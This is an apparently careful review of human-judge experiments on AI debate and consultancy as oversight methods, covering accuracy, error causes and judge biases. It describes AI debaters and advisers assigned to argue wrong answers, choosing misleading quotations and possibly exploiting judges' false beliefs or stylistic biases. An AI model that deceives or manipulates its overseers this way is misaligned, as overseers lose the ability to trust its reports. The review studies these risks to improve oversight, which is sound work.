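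Khan and colleagues recruited 30 judges at $35 an hour and trained them for a week on easier questions, showing them the right answers. After another week of harder questions, they kept 21 judges, chosen for agreeing with the others and writing good explanations. They did not select for accuracy because a real supervisor would not have the answers needed to measure it. In the main experiment, the judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions and never learned whether they were right. Each judge read finished transcripts in some sessions and commented between rounds in others.

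Judges were right 88% of the time with debate and 78% with consultancy. On a separate batch of questions with no arguments, they were right 60% of the time, somewhat better than guessing. In seven smaller, earlier experiments with different prompts, argument lengths and versions of GPT-4, debate accuracy stayed between 86% and 92%.

The judges also had a reasonable sense of when they were right. In Khan and colleagues' debates without comments, judges gave 65% of their verdicts with at least 75% confidence, and 94% of those were correct. The judges in Michael and colleagues' experiment were less reliable when they were very sure. In human debates, 88% of the verdicts they gave with at least 95% confidence were correct.

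| Experiment | Judges | Judge's access to the story | Debate | Accuracy with debate | Accuracy in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, single turn | 194 online workers | 90 seconds | One argument per side | 71.7% (largest group of questions) | 73.3% with quotations only |
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | 16 selected freelancers | Up to 5 minutes per judgment | One argument and one reply per side | 72.2% | 74.8% with quotations only |
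| Michael and colleagues | 19 debaters and researchers | None | Until the judge stops, 2.7 rounds on average | 84% | 74% with consultancy |
| Khan and colleagues | 21 trained workers | None | Three rounds between AI debaters | 88% | 78% with consultancy, 60% unaided |

### Why debate helped in the later experiments

Michael and colleagues suggest three reasons why debate worked for their judges but not for those in 2022. First, their debates could always continue for another round, so a debater who lied risked having to defend the lie. Second, their judges could ask questions. Third, their judges couldn't see the story, so they had to pay attention to the debaters. The judges in 2022 may have learned more from skimming the story than from the arguments, and largely ignored the arguments.

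The results from Khan and colleagues count against two of these reasons. Judges were no more accurate when they could comment between rounds than when they only read the finished debate, so debate can work without questions from the judge. Every debate in that experiment ended after three rounds, so debate can also work without the threat of another round.

More rounds may not help much either, at least with AI judges. Khan and colleagues' AI judges did best after one or two rounds. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that an AI judge was equally accurate after one-turn and two-turn debates. Human judges may be different, because they sometimes stop too soon if they can choose when to stop.

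That leaves the hidden story as the most likely explanation, partly because hiding it lowers judges' accuracy without debate. Judges in 2022 were right around 70% of the time using only the story, and around 75% with quotations added. Judges who can't see the story start at 50% or 60%, so debate has far more room to help.

The later judges were also more accurate in the end, at 84% and 88%, than judges in 2022 who had the arguments, the quotations and some time with the story, and a lower starting point can't explain that. The choice of questions may account for some of this gap, which is why Michael and colleagues warn against comparing the figures directly. Effort may have mattered too. The online workers in the single-turn experiment earned 15 cents a question plus 40 cents for a right answer, and most took less than a minute, while the later judges had training or practice and no time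 limit.

The later judges probably did not see much more quoted text. Michael and colleagues' debates revealed about 3.5% of a story on average, or roughly 1,000 characters, while the two sides in the single-turn experiment could together quote up to about 1,200 characters on a typical question. But the later debaters could choose their quotations in response to the other side. None of the four experiments changed only the judge's access to the story, so how much each difference contributed is a matter of judgement.

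### How judges reached the wrong answer

Michael et al. and Khan et al. each reviewed the sessions that ended in a wrong verdict and recorded the causes, often more than one per session. The table shows the share of wrong verdicts that involved each cause. A dash means that the researchers did not report that category.

| Cause of the wrong verdict | Debates, Michael | Debates, Khan | Consultancies, Michael | Consultancies, Khan |
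|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest side used its evidence badly | 46% | 67% | 20% | 13% |
| Judge was inattentive | 38% | 25% | 20% | 11% |
| Judge followed a false intuition | 29% | 5% | 24% | 3% |
| Judge stopped after one round | 25% | – | 8% | – |
| Honest side did not answer its opponent | 21% | 26% | 0% | – |
| Judge could not extract the key evidence from the dishonest adviser | – | – | 52% | 74% |

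Michael and colleagues had only about 25 wrong verdicts in human debates and another 25 in human consultancies, so one case changes a percentage in their columns by about four points. Khan and colleagues had 161 wrong verdicts out of 953, with judges wrong in 12% of debates and 22% of consultancies. The two teams also defined some causes of error differently, so only the large differences are informative.

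In debates, the most common cause of wrong verdicts was that the honest debater had used its evidence badly. Khan and colleagues often found that it had left out a quotation from the story that would have proved the right answer or disproved one of the opponent's claims. Sometimes it repeated an old quotation. These mistakes contributed to a wrong verdict in about 8% of all their debates. Better debaters ought to make fewer of them, though a better dishonest debater would also find more convincing quotations.

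Better debaters may not help much when an inattentive judge misreads the debate or misses a clear argument. A debater can repeat an important point, but has to guess that the judge missed it.

False intuitions played a part in 29% of the wrong verdicts in Michael and colleagues' debates but only 5% in Khan and colleagues'. One possible reason is that Michael and colleagues' debaters could read the judge's comments and probabilities after every round, so a dishonest debater could see which mistaken idea to encourage. In half of Khan and colleagues' set-ups, the debaters never heard from the judge. Human debaters may also have been better than GPT-4-Turbo at spotting what a judge wanted to believe.

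Errors from judges stopping too early are easier to fix. In a quarter of the wrong verdicts in human debates, the judge had stopped after the opening statements, before either side could answer the other. In another 8%, the judge changed sides and stopped immediately, so neither debater could challenge the new reasoning. Michael and colleagues suggest making judges wait another round in both situations. Khan and colleagues chose three rounds partly to avoid this problem.

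Consultancy mostly fails in a different way, with the dishonest adviser quoting passages that seem to support the wrong answer and avoiding those that would expose it. When the judge asks for evidence on the other side, the adviser says there is none. An honest adviser would say the same if it were true, and the judge has no good way to tell the two apart.

Michael and colleagues held regular sessions in which participants shared ways of getting more out of an adviser. They advised judges to:

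- ask for evidence against the other answer, since a request for evidence in its favour is easy to brush off
- describe how the other answer could be true and make the adviser disprove it
- ask the adviser to extend particular quotations, identified by line number
- ask about parts of the story that the adviser had not mentioned
- avoid trusting an adviser just for answering questions willingly.

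These tactics sometimes worked, but the adviser still chose what to show. In a debate the judge needs them less, because the opponent has read the story and has an incentive to find whatever the other side left out. This may be why judges' questions made no difference to accuracy in Khan and colleagues' debates.

### What more persuasive debaters did to accuracy

Developers would train AI debaters to win, so what matters for training is whether judges become more or less accurate as debaters become more persuasive. Khan and colleagues measured persuasiveness with Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often each will win. If debater 1 has a rating of *E*₁ and debater 2 a rating of *E*₂, debater 1 should win a share of debates equal to

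$$\frac{1}{1+10^{(E_2-E_1)/400}}.$$

The GPT-4-Turbo debater in the main human experiment had a rating of 141. The reference point, rated 0, was a plain version of Anthropic's Claude 2.1. GPT-4-Turbo would therefore beat this version of Claude 2.1 about 69% of the time.

Each debater also had one rating for when it was defending the right answer, *E*ᶜ, and another for when it was defending the wrong one, *E*ᴵ. When a debater argues against a copy of itself, the judge is right whenever the copy with the right answer wins, so

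$$\text{judge accuracy} = \frac{1}{1+10^{(E^I-E^C)/400}}.$$

When the debater's rating is 200 points higher for defending the right answer than the wrong one, the judge is right 76% of the time. Practice raises accuracy only if it helps the debater more when defending the right answer. If it helps equally on both sides, accuracy stays the same, however persuasive the debater becomes.

Greater persuasiveness helped the honest side more than the dishonest side in a tournament of 20 debaters, which Khan and colleagues built from four language models. They made the models more persuasive by having them write more drafts, having another model criticise a draft before a rewrite, or both. An AI judge decided the winners. The more persuasive a debater was overall, the larger its advantage when it had the right answer, and the more accurate the judge was when the debater argued against a copy of itself.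 The pattern was the same with three different AI judges. Kenton and colleagues later found a similar but smaller effect on a wider range of tasks, also with AI judges.

In consultancy, by contrast, choosing the most persuasive of several drafts helped dishonest advisers more than honest ones, and judges became less accurate. Khan and colleagues suspect that the models' ordinary training had already made them good at defending right answers, so most of the room for improvement was in defending wrong ones. An adviser who could persuade every judge of anything would leave accuracy at 50%.

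Stronger debaters used more and longer quotations that passed the check, which may partly explain the difference. An honest debater can find plenty of helpful quotations, and an opponent can answer a misleading one. An adviser has no opponent, and can become more persuasive by choosing misleading quotations more carefully.

The evidence from human judges supports the same conclusion, but there is much less of it. Khan and colleagues collected 519 verdicts on debates and consultancies by two weaker models, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5. Judges were less accurate in these debates than in any of the GPT-4 experiments, and the weaker advisers fooled them less. However, the questions were different, and the judges did about equally well with both models although the models' ratings differed by 139 points. People and AI judges seem to find different things persuasive.

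Michael and colleagues found a similar pattern. When humans argued instead of GPT-4, judge accuracy was higher in debate (84% versus 78%) and lower in consultancy (74% versus 80%), but neither difference was statistically significant.

These findings come from 2023 models, which were reluctant to lie or bad at it. Khan and colleagues found that a model assigned the wrong answer would often concede, even when told not to. A concession makes the judge look accurate without requiring any skill. The researchers reduced the problem by choosing tempting wrong answers and by writing prompts that didn't tell either debater whether its answer was right. Some of the honest side's advantage may still have come from the models' training to be honest. Today's models are much better at arguing and might also be much better at defending a wrong answer.

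The human debaters could lie, but Michael and colleagues acknowledge that there might be a strong dishonest strategy that none of their participants found or kept up for long enough. Picking the best of 16 drafts is also a much weaker form of practice than training a model over many thousands of debates.

### Whether the quotations did all the work

A judge who has not read the story can learn something from almost any quotation, so debate might look good in these experiments only because it gives the judge pieces of the story, not because it helps the judge decide whether an argument is sound. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) raise this objection in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* and note that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can see the text. Kenton and colleagues had already called the judge's handicap artificial.

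Several results support the objection. In the single-turn experiment from 2022, quotations helped but arguments did not. Khan and colleagues found that an AI judge was most accurate with quotations alone, less accurate with both quotations and arguments, and least accurate with arguments alone. Without quotations, a dishonest debater could make things up. When it could add arguments to the quotations, it could try to explain the evidence away. Of the 16 human judges who answered a survey during the project, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations.

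The comparison with consultancy is the best evidence that judges in debates don't benefit simply from seeing more of the story. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, human advisers revealed 5.8% of the story on average, compared with 3.5% in human debates, but their judges were ten percentage points less accurate. An opponent seems to help by bringing up passages that the other side would rather hide.

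This help may depend more on having a second source of evidence than on the exchange between the debaters. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* includes a double consultancy condition, in which the judge reads two advisers who argue for opposite answers without responding to each other. On the easier questions, the AI judge was right 82.5% of the time with debate, 82.2% with double consultancy and 73.5% with a single adviser. On the harder questions, the figures were 65.7%, 62.0% and 56.7%. Most of the improvement over a single adviser came from hearing both sides, and the debaters' replies added a little on the harder questions.

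*Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) uses the same kind of test with an AI judge, and justifies hiding the text by arguing that this makes the result depend more on reasoning. The comparison of quotations and arguments suggests otherwise, because the AI judge did best when it had quotations but no reasoning to read. The test is better at measuring whether two opposed experts will bring out the evidence a judge needs.

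That is still useful to measure, because a supervisor who can't read all the relevant material needs someone to find the important parts. The judges in Michael and colleagues' debates came within about nine points of the estimated ceiling after seeing a few sentences of each story. But the method needs evidence that the judge can trust. Khan and colleagues point out that without checked quotations a debater could invent an alternative story. They suggest that debates in other fields might need other kinds of evidence, such as simulations in mathematics or experimental data in physics. Michael and colleagues worry about knowledge that nobody can quote, such as an expert's intuition built from thousands of cases.

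The results are also weak evidence about judges who have all the facts but struggle with the reasoning. Khan and colleagues recommended hidden text partly because debate showed no benefit in their trials without it, which used AI judges. For human judges, the main evidence comes from Carro and colleagues, who hid no text and relied on the judges' lack of expertise to create the gap between judges and debaters. They still found that debate made judges more accurate. Many of these judges already believed a wrong answer, whereas nearly all the judges who answered questions about science-fiction stories began close to even odds.

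## Judges who start out believing the wrong answer

A judge who already has an opinion about a story may have reason to resist one side's account of it, unlike a judge who has never heard of the story. The opinion determines which side the judge favors at first, and it can also change how convincing each argument seems. An honest debater with stronger arguments can overcome the judge's initial view by arguing for longer, but not if that view makes the stronger arguments seem weak.

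### How a belief changes the strength of an argument

Confirmation bias is the tendency to notice, trust and remember evidence that supports what one already believes. In a 1979 experiment, the psychologists Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave the same two invented studies to students who supported the death penalty and students who opposed it. One study suggested that the death penalty deterred murder, and the other that it didn't. Students on each side found the study that agreed with them more convincing, and said that reading both had strengthened their original view.

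Judges in a debate also see evidence on both sides, so if people generally behave like these students, a balanced debate could push judges with opposite beliefs further apart.

The same pattern appears on less charged subjects. In *I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (2014), about 660 people rated two studies of violent video games, one that found an effect on players and one that didn't. People who already believed in such effects rated the first study 4.71 on average and the second 3.21, while sceptics rated them 3.36 and 4.15.

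In *For Everyday Arguments Prior Beliefs Play a Larger Role on Perceived Quality* (Deans-Browne and Singmann, 2026), participants said how true or false they thought eight political claims were, then rated good and bad arguments about them. They could tell the good arguments from the bad ones, but their ratings depended much more on whether they agreed with an argument. This effect was roughly three times that of quality, according to PsyPost's *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions*. FORRT's replication database entry, *For everyday arguments prior beliefs play a larger role on perceived argument*, lists one successful replication, though Deans-Browne and colleagues ran that one too.

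A variation on the earlier invented example shows how this could affect a debate. In that example, a judge who gave the true answer a 30% chance passed 50% in the third round, because the honest debater's arguments raised the log-odds of the true answer by 0.6 a round and the dishonest debater's lowered them by only 0.2. Suppose the judge instead gives unwelcome arguments half their proper weight and welcome ones one and a half times theirs. Each side's arguments then shift the log-odds by 0.3 a round, so they cancel out and the judge stays at 30% however long the debate lasts. With any stronger bias, the judge moves further from the true answer each round.

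Doubting an argument because its conclusion seems unlikely can be reasonable. Someone who reads that a herbal tea cures cancer is right to suspect the study, and a judge with good background knowledge should use it. But a judge with false background beliefs will doubt arguments in the same way and feel just as justified.

I would also be careful about applying these experiments to debate. They measure how people rate single, unanswered arguments, whereas a debate judge hears replies and has to choose between two answers. Deans-Browne and Singmann also used political claims, on which people may hold strong views and there may be no correct answer. Carro and colleagues describe an experiment somewhat closer to debate, in which Li Shi and colleagues (2024) showed people arguments between several AI personas on controversial issues. The arguments changed beliefs no more than an ordinary presentation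 of search results did, but they gave some protection to people who were especially prone to bias.

### Sceptical and mainstream judges of COVID-19 claims

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) surveyed 650 Americans about COVID-19 and selected 68 of them, based on their beliefs, to judge AI debates. Half held mainstream scientific views, and half were sceptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective.

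The judges then decided whether specific claims about COVID-19 were true or false, for example that cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. The researchers balanced true and false claims, so guessing would score about 50%. Each judge gave a verdict and a confidence rating, went through three rounds of debate or consultancy, and then gave both again. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, played the debaters and the adviser. It could cite web pages from a pool that included both accurate sources and real misinformation, and the judges couldn't look up the sources. For consultancy, the researchers instructed it to put winning ahead of complete honesty.

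Judges were right 70.1% of the time with debate, and about 60% of the time with consultancy. The advantage of debate was 15.2 percentage points for mainstream judges and 4.7 points for sceptics. Together with the odds ratios in the paper, these gains suggest the following approximate accuracies:

| Judges | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | about 56% | about 71% |
| Sceptical | about 64% | about 69% |

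The sceptics were therefore probably a little better than mainstream judges with a single adviser (consultancy), and the two groups were about equal with debate. Rahman and colleagues suggest that debate evens out the two groups by exposing mainstream judges to competing evidence. Alternatively, sceptics may distrust advisers in general, which helps when half of the advisers are arguing for the wrong answer. Both explanations may be unnecessary, because the differences between the groups were not statistically significant (*p* = 0.11 for consultancy and 0.66 for debate). Nor was there a significant difference in how much debate helped each group (*p* = 0.13).

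The clearest result concerns confidence. Rahman and colleagues measured it with the Brier score, which compares how confident a judge was in each verdict with whether the verdict was right. If *c* is the judge's confidence as a fraction, and *o* is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, then over *n* verdicts

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i - o_i)^2.$$

Lower scores are better, and a judge who always reported 50% confidence would score 0.25. The judges started slightly worse, at 0.272 before debate and 0.266 before consultancy. Debate improved the score to 0.231. Consultancy, in which judges talked to a single adviser, worsened it to 0.335. That is worse than always reporting 50%, because judges became very confident in verdicts that were often wrong.

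The debaters persuaded people mostly with facts. Rahman and colleagues had two AI models label the persuasion tactics in each transcript. By both models' labels, debaters presented evidence that conflicted with the other side in about 67% of cases, compared with 43% to 56% for single advisers. The debaters' figure was about the same whether the judge was mainstream or sceptical, which makes sense because the debaters didn't know what the judge believed. Appeals to emotion and attempts to build rapport were rare.

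The ten-point advantage is hard to interpret because the debate judges were a better group on average and had already practised on six or seven claims. All 68 judges did consultancy, and the researchers then invited 51 of them back for debate, choosing those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. Comparing the same 51 people in both conditions would have removed the difference in selection but not in practice.

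The other feature is how the groups were labelled. We can't infer what someone thinks about every claim in the experiment from their scepticism about vaccines. For example, one claim was that men often have higher antibody levels than women after exposure, and another was that flight has helped bats evolve protection against viruses. A language model matched claims to the survey questions that each judge had answered, but a sceptic could still easily start out right about a claim and a mainstream judge wrong. In that case, we can learn little about judges who begin with the wrong answer by comparing the two groups.

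The results are broken down by group only for COVID-19. An earlier version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* tested climate claims only on AI judges. The abstract of the NeurIPS version reports that human judges did 4 to 10% better with debate across both topics. The average gain on COVID-19 was about ten points, so the 4% is probably for climate.

### Debates about little-known technologies

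Carro and colleagues measured more directly whether each judge started out right. They chose ten scientific and technological topics that they expected few people to know well, such as exascale computing, lab-grown embryo models and mirror molecules (mirror-image versions of molecules found in living things). For each topic they wrote a true general statement, a false one and ten pairs of specific claims, for 100 pairs in total. Someone who believes the false general statement should tend to pick the false specific claims as well.

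For one topic, supersonic aircraft, the false general statement is that nobody has built an aircraft that reliably flies at or above the speed of sound. One of the specific pairs of claims is about American policy in the 1970s. The true claim is that the United States held back an existing market by banning supersonic passenger flights. The false claim is that it funded exploratory research and gave up when the idea proved unworkable. In the debate, the honest side pointed out that Concorde, a supersonic airliner, entered commercial service in 1976. The dishonest side answered, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." That argument makes sense to a judge who believes the false general statement, but not to one who has heard of Concorde.

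Participants first chose between the two general statements, and the researchers grouped them by whether they chose the right one. They then chose between the two specific claims and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Next, they either read a three-round debate, with at most 100 words per turn, or questioned a single adviser for three rounds. After an attention check question, they chose between the same two claims again. Each person judged only one claim, so nobody could learn from one debate how to handle the next.

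The table gives the results for judges who worked alone. Confidence is the average rating.

| Judges | Number | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, right general view | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% | 55 | 66 |
| Debate, wrong general view | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% | 61 | 70 |
| Debate, all | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 58 | 68 |
| Consultancy, right general view | 48 | 60.4% | 58.3% | 58 | 73 |
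| Consultancy, wrong general view | 32 | 37.5% | 34.4% | 57 | 74 |
| Consultancy, all | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 57 | 73 |

The overall gain from debate was statistically significant (*p* = 0.028 after correction for multiple tests). The gain was 24 points among judges with a wrong general view and 8.5 points among those with a right one, but neither was significant separately. Debate also narrowed the gap between the two groups from 42 points to 26, whereas the students in the death penalty experiment said they had moved further apart after reading evidence on both sides. Even after debate, judges with a wrong general view were wrong more often than right.

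Consultancy did not improve judges' accuracy, but it raised their confidence by 16 points, compared with 10 for debate. Half of the advisers argued for the right answer, so an accuracy of 48.8% means that judges believed dishonest advisers at least as often as honest ones.

### Who changed their minds

Carro and colleagues report the percentage of all judges in each group who moved from a wrong answer to the right one, and the percentage who moved the other way. The table below converts these percentages to numbers of people and divides each number by the total number of judges who could have made that move.

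| Judges | Began wrong and switched to the right answer | Began right and switched to the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, right general view | 6 of 18 (33%) | 2 of 29 (7%) |
| Debate, wrong general view | 13 of 36 (36%) | 2 of 9 (22%) |
| Debate, all | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) |
| Consultancy, right general view | 10 of 19 (53%) | 11 of 29 (38%) |
| Consultancy, wrong general view | 6 of 20 (30%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
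| Consultancy, all | 16 of 39 (41%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |

Debate corrected about a third of the judges who began wrong, whichever general view they held. Of the 23 judges who changed sides, 19 moved to the right answer. If 23 judges had changed sides at random, only 13 or 14 would have moved to the right answer, because more judges started out wrong than right.

Surprisingly, consultancy, which uses a single adviser, corrected slightly more of the judges who started out wrong than debate did. But it also misled 44% of the judges who started out right, while debate misled 11%. Debate's main advantage in this experiment was that fewer judges abandoned a correct answer.

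Stubbornness doesn't seem to have been the main problem. In consultancy, 34 of the 80 judges changed sides. If advisers argued against the first answer of about half the judges, and judges rarely abandon an answer their adviser supports, then the large majority of judges whose adviser disagreed with them gave in. Judges were willing to believe almost any confident account of a technology they knew little about. In debate, where an opponent contradicted the first speaker, only a quarter changed sides. So an opponent makes judges less likely to change sides, especially from the right answer to the wrong one.

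The consultancy figures still show some sign of bias. Judges whose general view was right gave up a correct answer less often than judges whose general view was wrong (38% against 58%), and adopted one more often (53% against 30%). One would expect this if people accept specific claims more easily when they fit a broader belief. The groups are small, though, and one has only 12 people.

### How much to make of 57.6%

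Debate judges began at 41.3% accuracy and consultancy judges at 51.3%. This complicates the comparison because even random changes of mind help a group that starts below 50%. If the debate judges had switched sides at the rates seen in consultancy, they would have improved to about 47% without having learned anything. Judges who started at 51.3% and switched at the rates seen in debate would have ended at about 63%.

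The low start therefore exaggerates debate's advantage over consultancy but doesn't fully account for it. Debate raised accuracy by 16 points and consultancy lowered it by 2.5, a difference of nearly 19 points. If both groups had started at the same accuracy, the difference would be between 10 and 14 points. In final verdicts alone, debate was ahead by 9 points, which could easily be chance in groups of this size.

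The judges' final accuracy was also low, at 58% (53 of 92). The margin of error is about ten points either way, so the result is compatible with guessing. Judges in the experiments with hidden stories reached 84% and 88%. If AI developers trained debaters on verdicts like the ones in this experiment, they would reward the wrong debater about 42% of the time.

Several differences could explain the gap. The judges in the story experiments had training or practice and could trust the quotations, while these judges had a single attempt and no verified evidence. A judge who had never heard of Concorde could only compare the two sides' claims. Rahman and colleagues' judges, who did better at 70.1%, saw citations but couldn't follow them up.

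Some of the questions may also be flawed. The researchers wrote the statements themselves and didn't have experts in each field check them. One general statement they count as true is that 3D printing has enabled the artificial fabrication of human organs. A well-informed participant might reject this because printed tissue is a long way from a working organ, and the experiment would then have classed that person as having a wrong general view. Flaws like this would put some participants in the wrong group and probably make both debate and consultancy look less effective than they are.

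Pay also differed between the two conditions, averaging £16.93 an hour for debate and £11.48 for consultancy, because the researchers adjusted it as they learned how long the tasks took. Across all five human conditions, they discarded about a quarter of the roughly 690 responses. Some came from people who had failed the attention check or finished too quickly, and others were removed at random so that the two general views would be about equally common. I doubt any of this produced the main result, but it is a reason to replicate the study with more judges in each condition.

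### Using only the confident verdicts

If judges know when they are likely to be right, developers could keep the verdicts that judges are sure about and discard the others. Carro and colleagues tested this on verdicts from single judges and from group judges who had read a debate alone but not yet discussed it. Without a filter, 61.3% of the verdicts were correct. Keeping only those with a confidence of at least 75 raised this to 74.0%. A cut-off of 85 raised it to 75.0%, but left only 27.6% of the verdicts.

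The other 72% of verdicts were therefore right only about 56% of the time. Judges were right more often when they were more confident, but a quarter of their most confident verdicts were still wrong. Khan and colleagues' judges were right in 94% of the verdicts they were at least 75% sure of. Filtering verdicts by confidence therefore seems to work much better when judges are already good at the task, although developers would need it most when judges do poorly.

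Keeping only confident verdicts could also introduce a bias. On subjects where a false belief is common and strongly held, it might select the people who are surest of that belief. Judges with a wrong general view were slightly more confident than the others, both before the debate (61 against 55) and after it (70 against 66). Judges who started with lower confidence gained about 4 percentage points more from debate, but this difference was not statistically significant.

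Confidence was even less informative after consultancy. Judges' average confidence was 73 out of 100, but fewer than half of their verdicts were correct. The scale ran from "not at all confident" to "extremely confident", so a rating of 73 doesn't quite mean that a judge expected to be right 73% of the time. But Rahman and colleagues found the same problem with their Brier scores, and a system that discarded unconfident verdicts after consultancy would mostly keep those of judges who had just heard from a persuasive adviser.

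### Whether a correction spreads to related claims

Somebody who learns that Concorde carried passengers ought to revise other beliefs about supersonic flight. If debate only changes the answer to the question at hand, judges may be learning to repeat a conclusion they don't understand. In another condition, Carro and colleagues had 89 judges read a debate on one specific claim and then answer a question about a different claim on the same topic. For example, after the debate on American policy in the 1970s, they might be asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or only a test flight.

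Judges were 50.6% accurate on the claim they answered before the debate and 58.4% accurate on a related claim afterwards. The final figure was not significantly above chance (plausible range 49% to 67%). The gain is also hard to interpret because the two claims were different, and the second may have been easier.

Judges finished with almost the same accuracy whether they answered about the claim in the debate (57.6%) or a related one (58.4%), and the researchers conclude that the benefit seems to transfer. This is weak evidence, because the uncertainty on the difference runs from 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other. The data fit a sizeable loss in transfer about as well as no loss.

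Judges with a wrong general view improved from 31.3% to 47.9%, while those with a right one fell from 73.2% to 70.7%. If debate affects related claims, it seems to do so by correcting false general beliefs. The experiment made such corrections more likely than in an ordinary debate, because the rules required each debater to argue consistently with the true or false general statement. An honest debater defending the existence of supersonic aircraft will naturally give the judge a fact that helps with the next question, whereas a debate over a narrow detail, such as the date of a ban, might not.

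### Where the two experiments agree

In both experiments, judges did better after hearing two opposing sides than after questioning a single adviser, who made them more certain but not more accurate. The agreement matters because the experiments have different weaknesses. Rahman and colleagues used a more carefully selected group for debate than for consultancy, but their judges started with similar Brier scores in both conditions. Carro and colleagues used different people in each condition, and the groups started at different levels of accuracy, but no one had practised beforehand.

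Neither experiment found that debate made judges who started with mistaken views worse off. Among judges in the technology experiment whose general view was wrong, 13 moved to the right answer and 2 moved away from it. Sceptics about COVID-19 did slightly better with debate than with consultancy. Balanced arguments did not drive judges with mistaken views and the other judges further apart in either experiment.

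Mainstream judges gained more from debate in the COVID-19 study, while judges with a wrong general view gained more in the technology study. Neither difference is reliable, and the COVID-19 sceptics aren't equivalent to the technology judges with a wrong general view. Before the debate, those technology judges had an 80% error rate on the specific claims, whereas the sceptics seem to have been about as accurate as everyone else in their study.

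The studies also tested beliefs of different strength. People have had years to form opinions about vaccines, and they may belong to communities that share those opinions. Carro and colleagues chose unfamiliar subjects, partly because confirmation bias depends on how familiar people are with a topic. Their judges began with an average confidence of 58 out of 100, so many of the wrong beliefs that debate corrected may have been little more than guesses. The larger correction came where beliefs were weaker, which fits what we know about confirmation bias. However, no experiment has varied the strength of a belief while keeping the questions and debaters the same.

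In both experiments, the debaters didn't know what the human judge believed. Debaters trained against the same people for long enough could learn which false beliefs are common and build on them. Michael and colleagues' human debaters could see their judge's probabilities and may already have done something similar. In a separate test, Rahman and colleagues told their debaters about the judge. This did no harm, but the judges in that test were AI models playing the human participants.

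## Speaking order, length and style of argument

A judge with no prior belief can still favour a debater for speaking first, writing more or sounding more expert, regardless of who is right. If these things win verdicts, training debaters on the verdicts will reward them.

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, October 2026) reports how much style alone influenced 369 people who judged AI-written debates about detective stories.

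### Four styles of argument

The Brown University team used four short mysteries with published solutions. In each story, one debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent character, chosen because readers on a mystery website often suspected them. In one story, a diamond necklace disappears from a bedroom during a cocktail party. The culprit, Fiona, wore pointed heels that leave dents in the carpet, and the innocent suspect, a colonel, wore a baggy suit with large pockets.

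Both debaters had the whole story and could not invent facts, but judges saw only the debate, which was roughly 600 to 830 words long. Each debater first retold the case using facts that suited its side, then made its accusation, then rebutted the other's. Liu and colleagues rewrote one debater's accusation and rebuttal in a style designed to exploit one of four biases:

- Anchoring is the tendency to judge later information against whatever came first. The altered debater kept returning to one fact from its opening and treated the opponent's evidence as an attempt to outweigh it.
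- Fallacy oversight is the tendency to accept flawed reasoning without noticing the flaw. The altered debater used one of seven common fallacies, such as attacking an exaggerated version of the opponent's claim or pretending that only two explanations exist.
- Pro-jargon bias is the tendency to take technical language as a sign of expertise. The altered debater described ordinary facts in legal or forensic terms that added no information.
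- Verbosity bias is the tendency to prefer longer answers. The altered debater gave an extra reason for its accusation, with supporting facts.

Each story had one unaltered debate and sixteen altered ones, for a total of 68 debates across all stories. For each style, two versions altered the honest debater, who accused the culprit, and two altered the dishonest debater.

### Separating influence from correctness

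Altering both honest and dishonest debaters' arguments lets the experimenters measure how often judges pick the altered side, whether or not it is right. A style can push judges towards the truth or away from it, depending on who uses it. If judges were swayed by jargon, adding it only to dishonest debaters' arguments would have lowered accuracy and made jargon look harmful, while adding it only to honest debaters' arguments would have raised accuracy and made it look helpful.

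Side A always spoke first. Judges chose side A 66.9% of the time when it had the altered style, and 49.7% of the time when side B had it. The style pulled judges towards A in one group and away from A in the other, so the gap of 17.2 points counts its pull twice. Half the gap is 8.6 points, which is the study's main result. To test it, Liu and colleagues fitted a model in log-odds, where *P* is the probability that a judge picks side A:

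$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \alpha + \beta X.$$

*X* is 1 if side A has the altered style, −1 if side B has it, and 0 if neither does. The constant *α* measures any general leaning towards side A, and *β* measures the effect of the style. The estimate of *β* was 0.37, where zero would mean that style made no difference.

### How the judges responded

The team recruited 400 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and excluded 31, nearly all for reading implausibly fast. Each person practised on a short debate with feedback and then judged one real debate. They earned $4.50, plus 50 cents for picking the culprit.

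The 8.6-point shift has a 95% interval of 2.9 to 14.2 points (*p* = 0.002). The evidence for any particular style is much weaker, because only 72 to 76 people judged each one.

| Style | Shift towards the altered side (points) | 95% interval | Judges who identified the altered side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 | 32% |
| Fallacies | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 | 24% |
| Jargon | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 | 28% |
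| Length | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 | 35% |

All four intervals include zero, and the differences between the styles could easily be due to chance. The data support the claim that these styles as a group sway judges, but not that jargon or fallacies do so on their own.

The estimate for length, the largest, may not reflect a bias, because the longer argument also contained a second reason and more facts from the story. A judge can sensibly give more weight to two reasons than to one. A cleaner test would have used a longer argument with no added evidence.

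Judges were poor at noticing the altered styles. After giving their verdict, 55% of those who had read an altered debate reported some biased arguing, but so did 49% of those who had read an unaltered one. Only 30% identified the altered side, and 11% identified the style.

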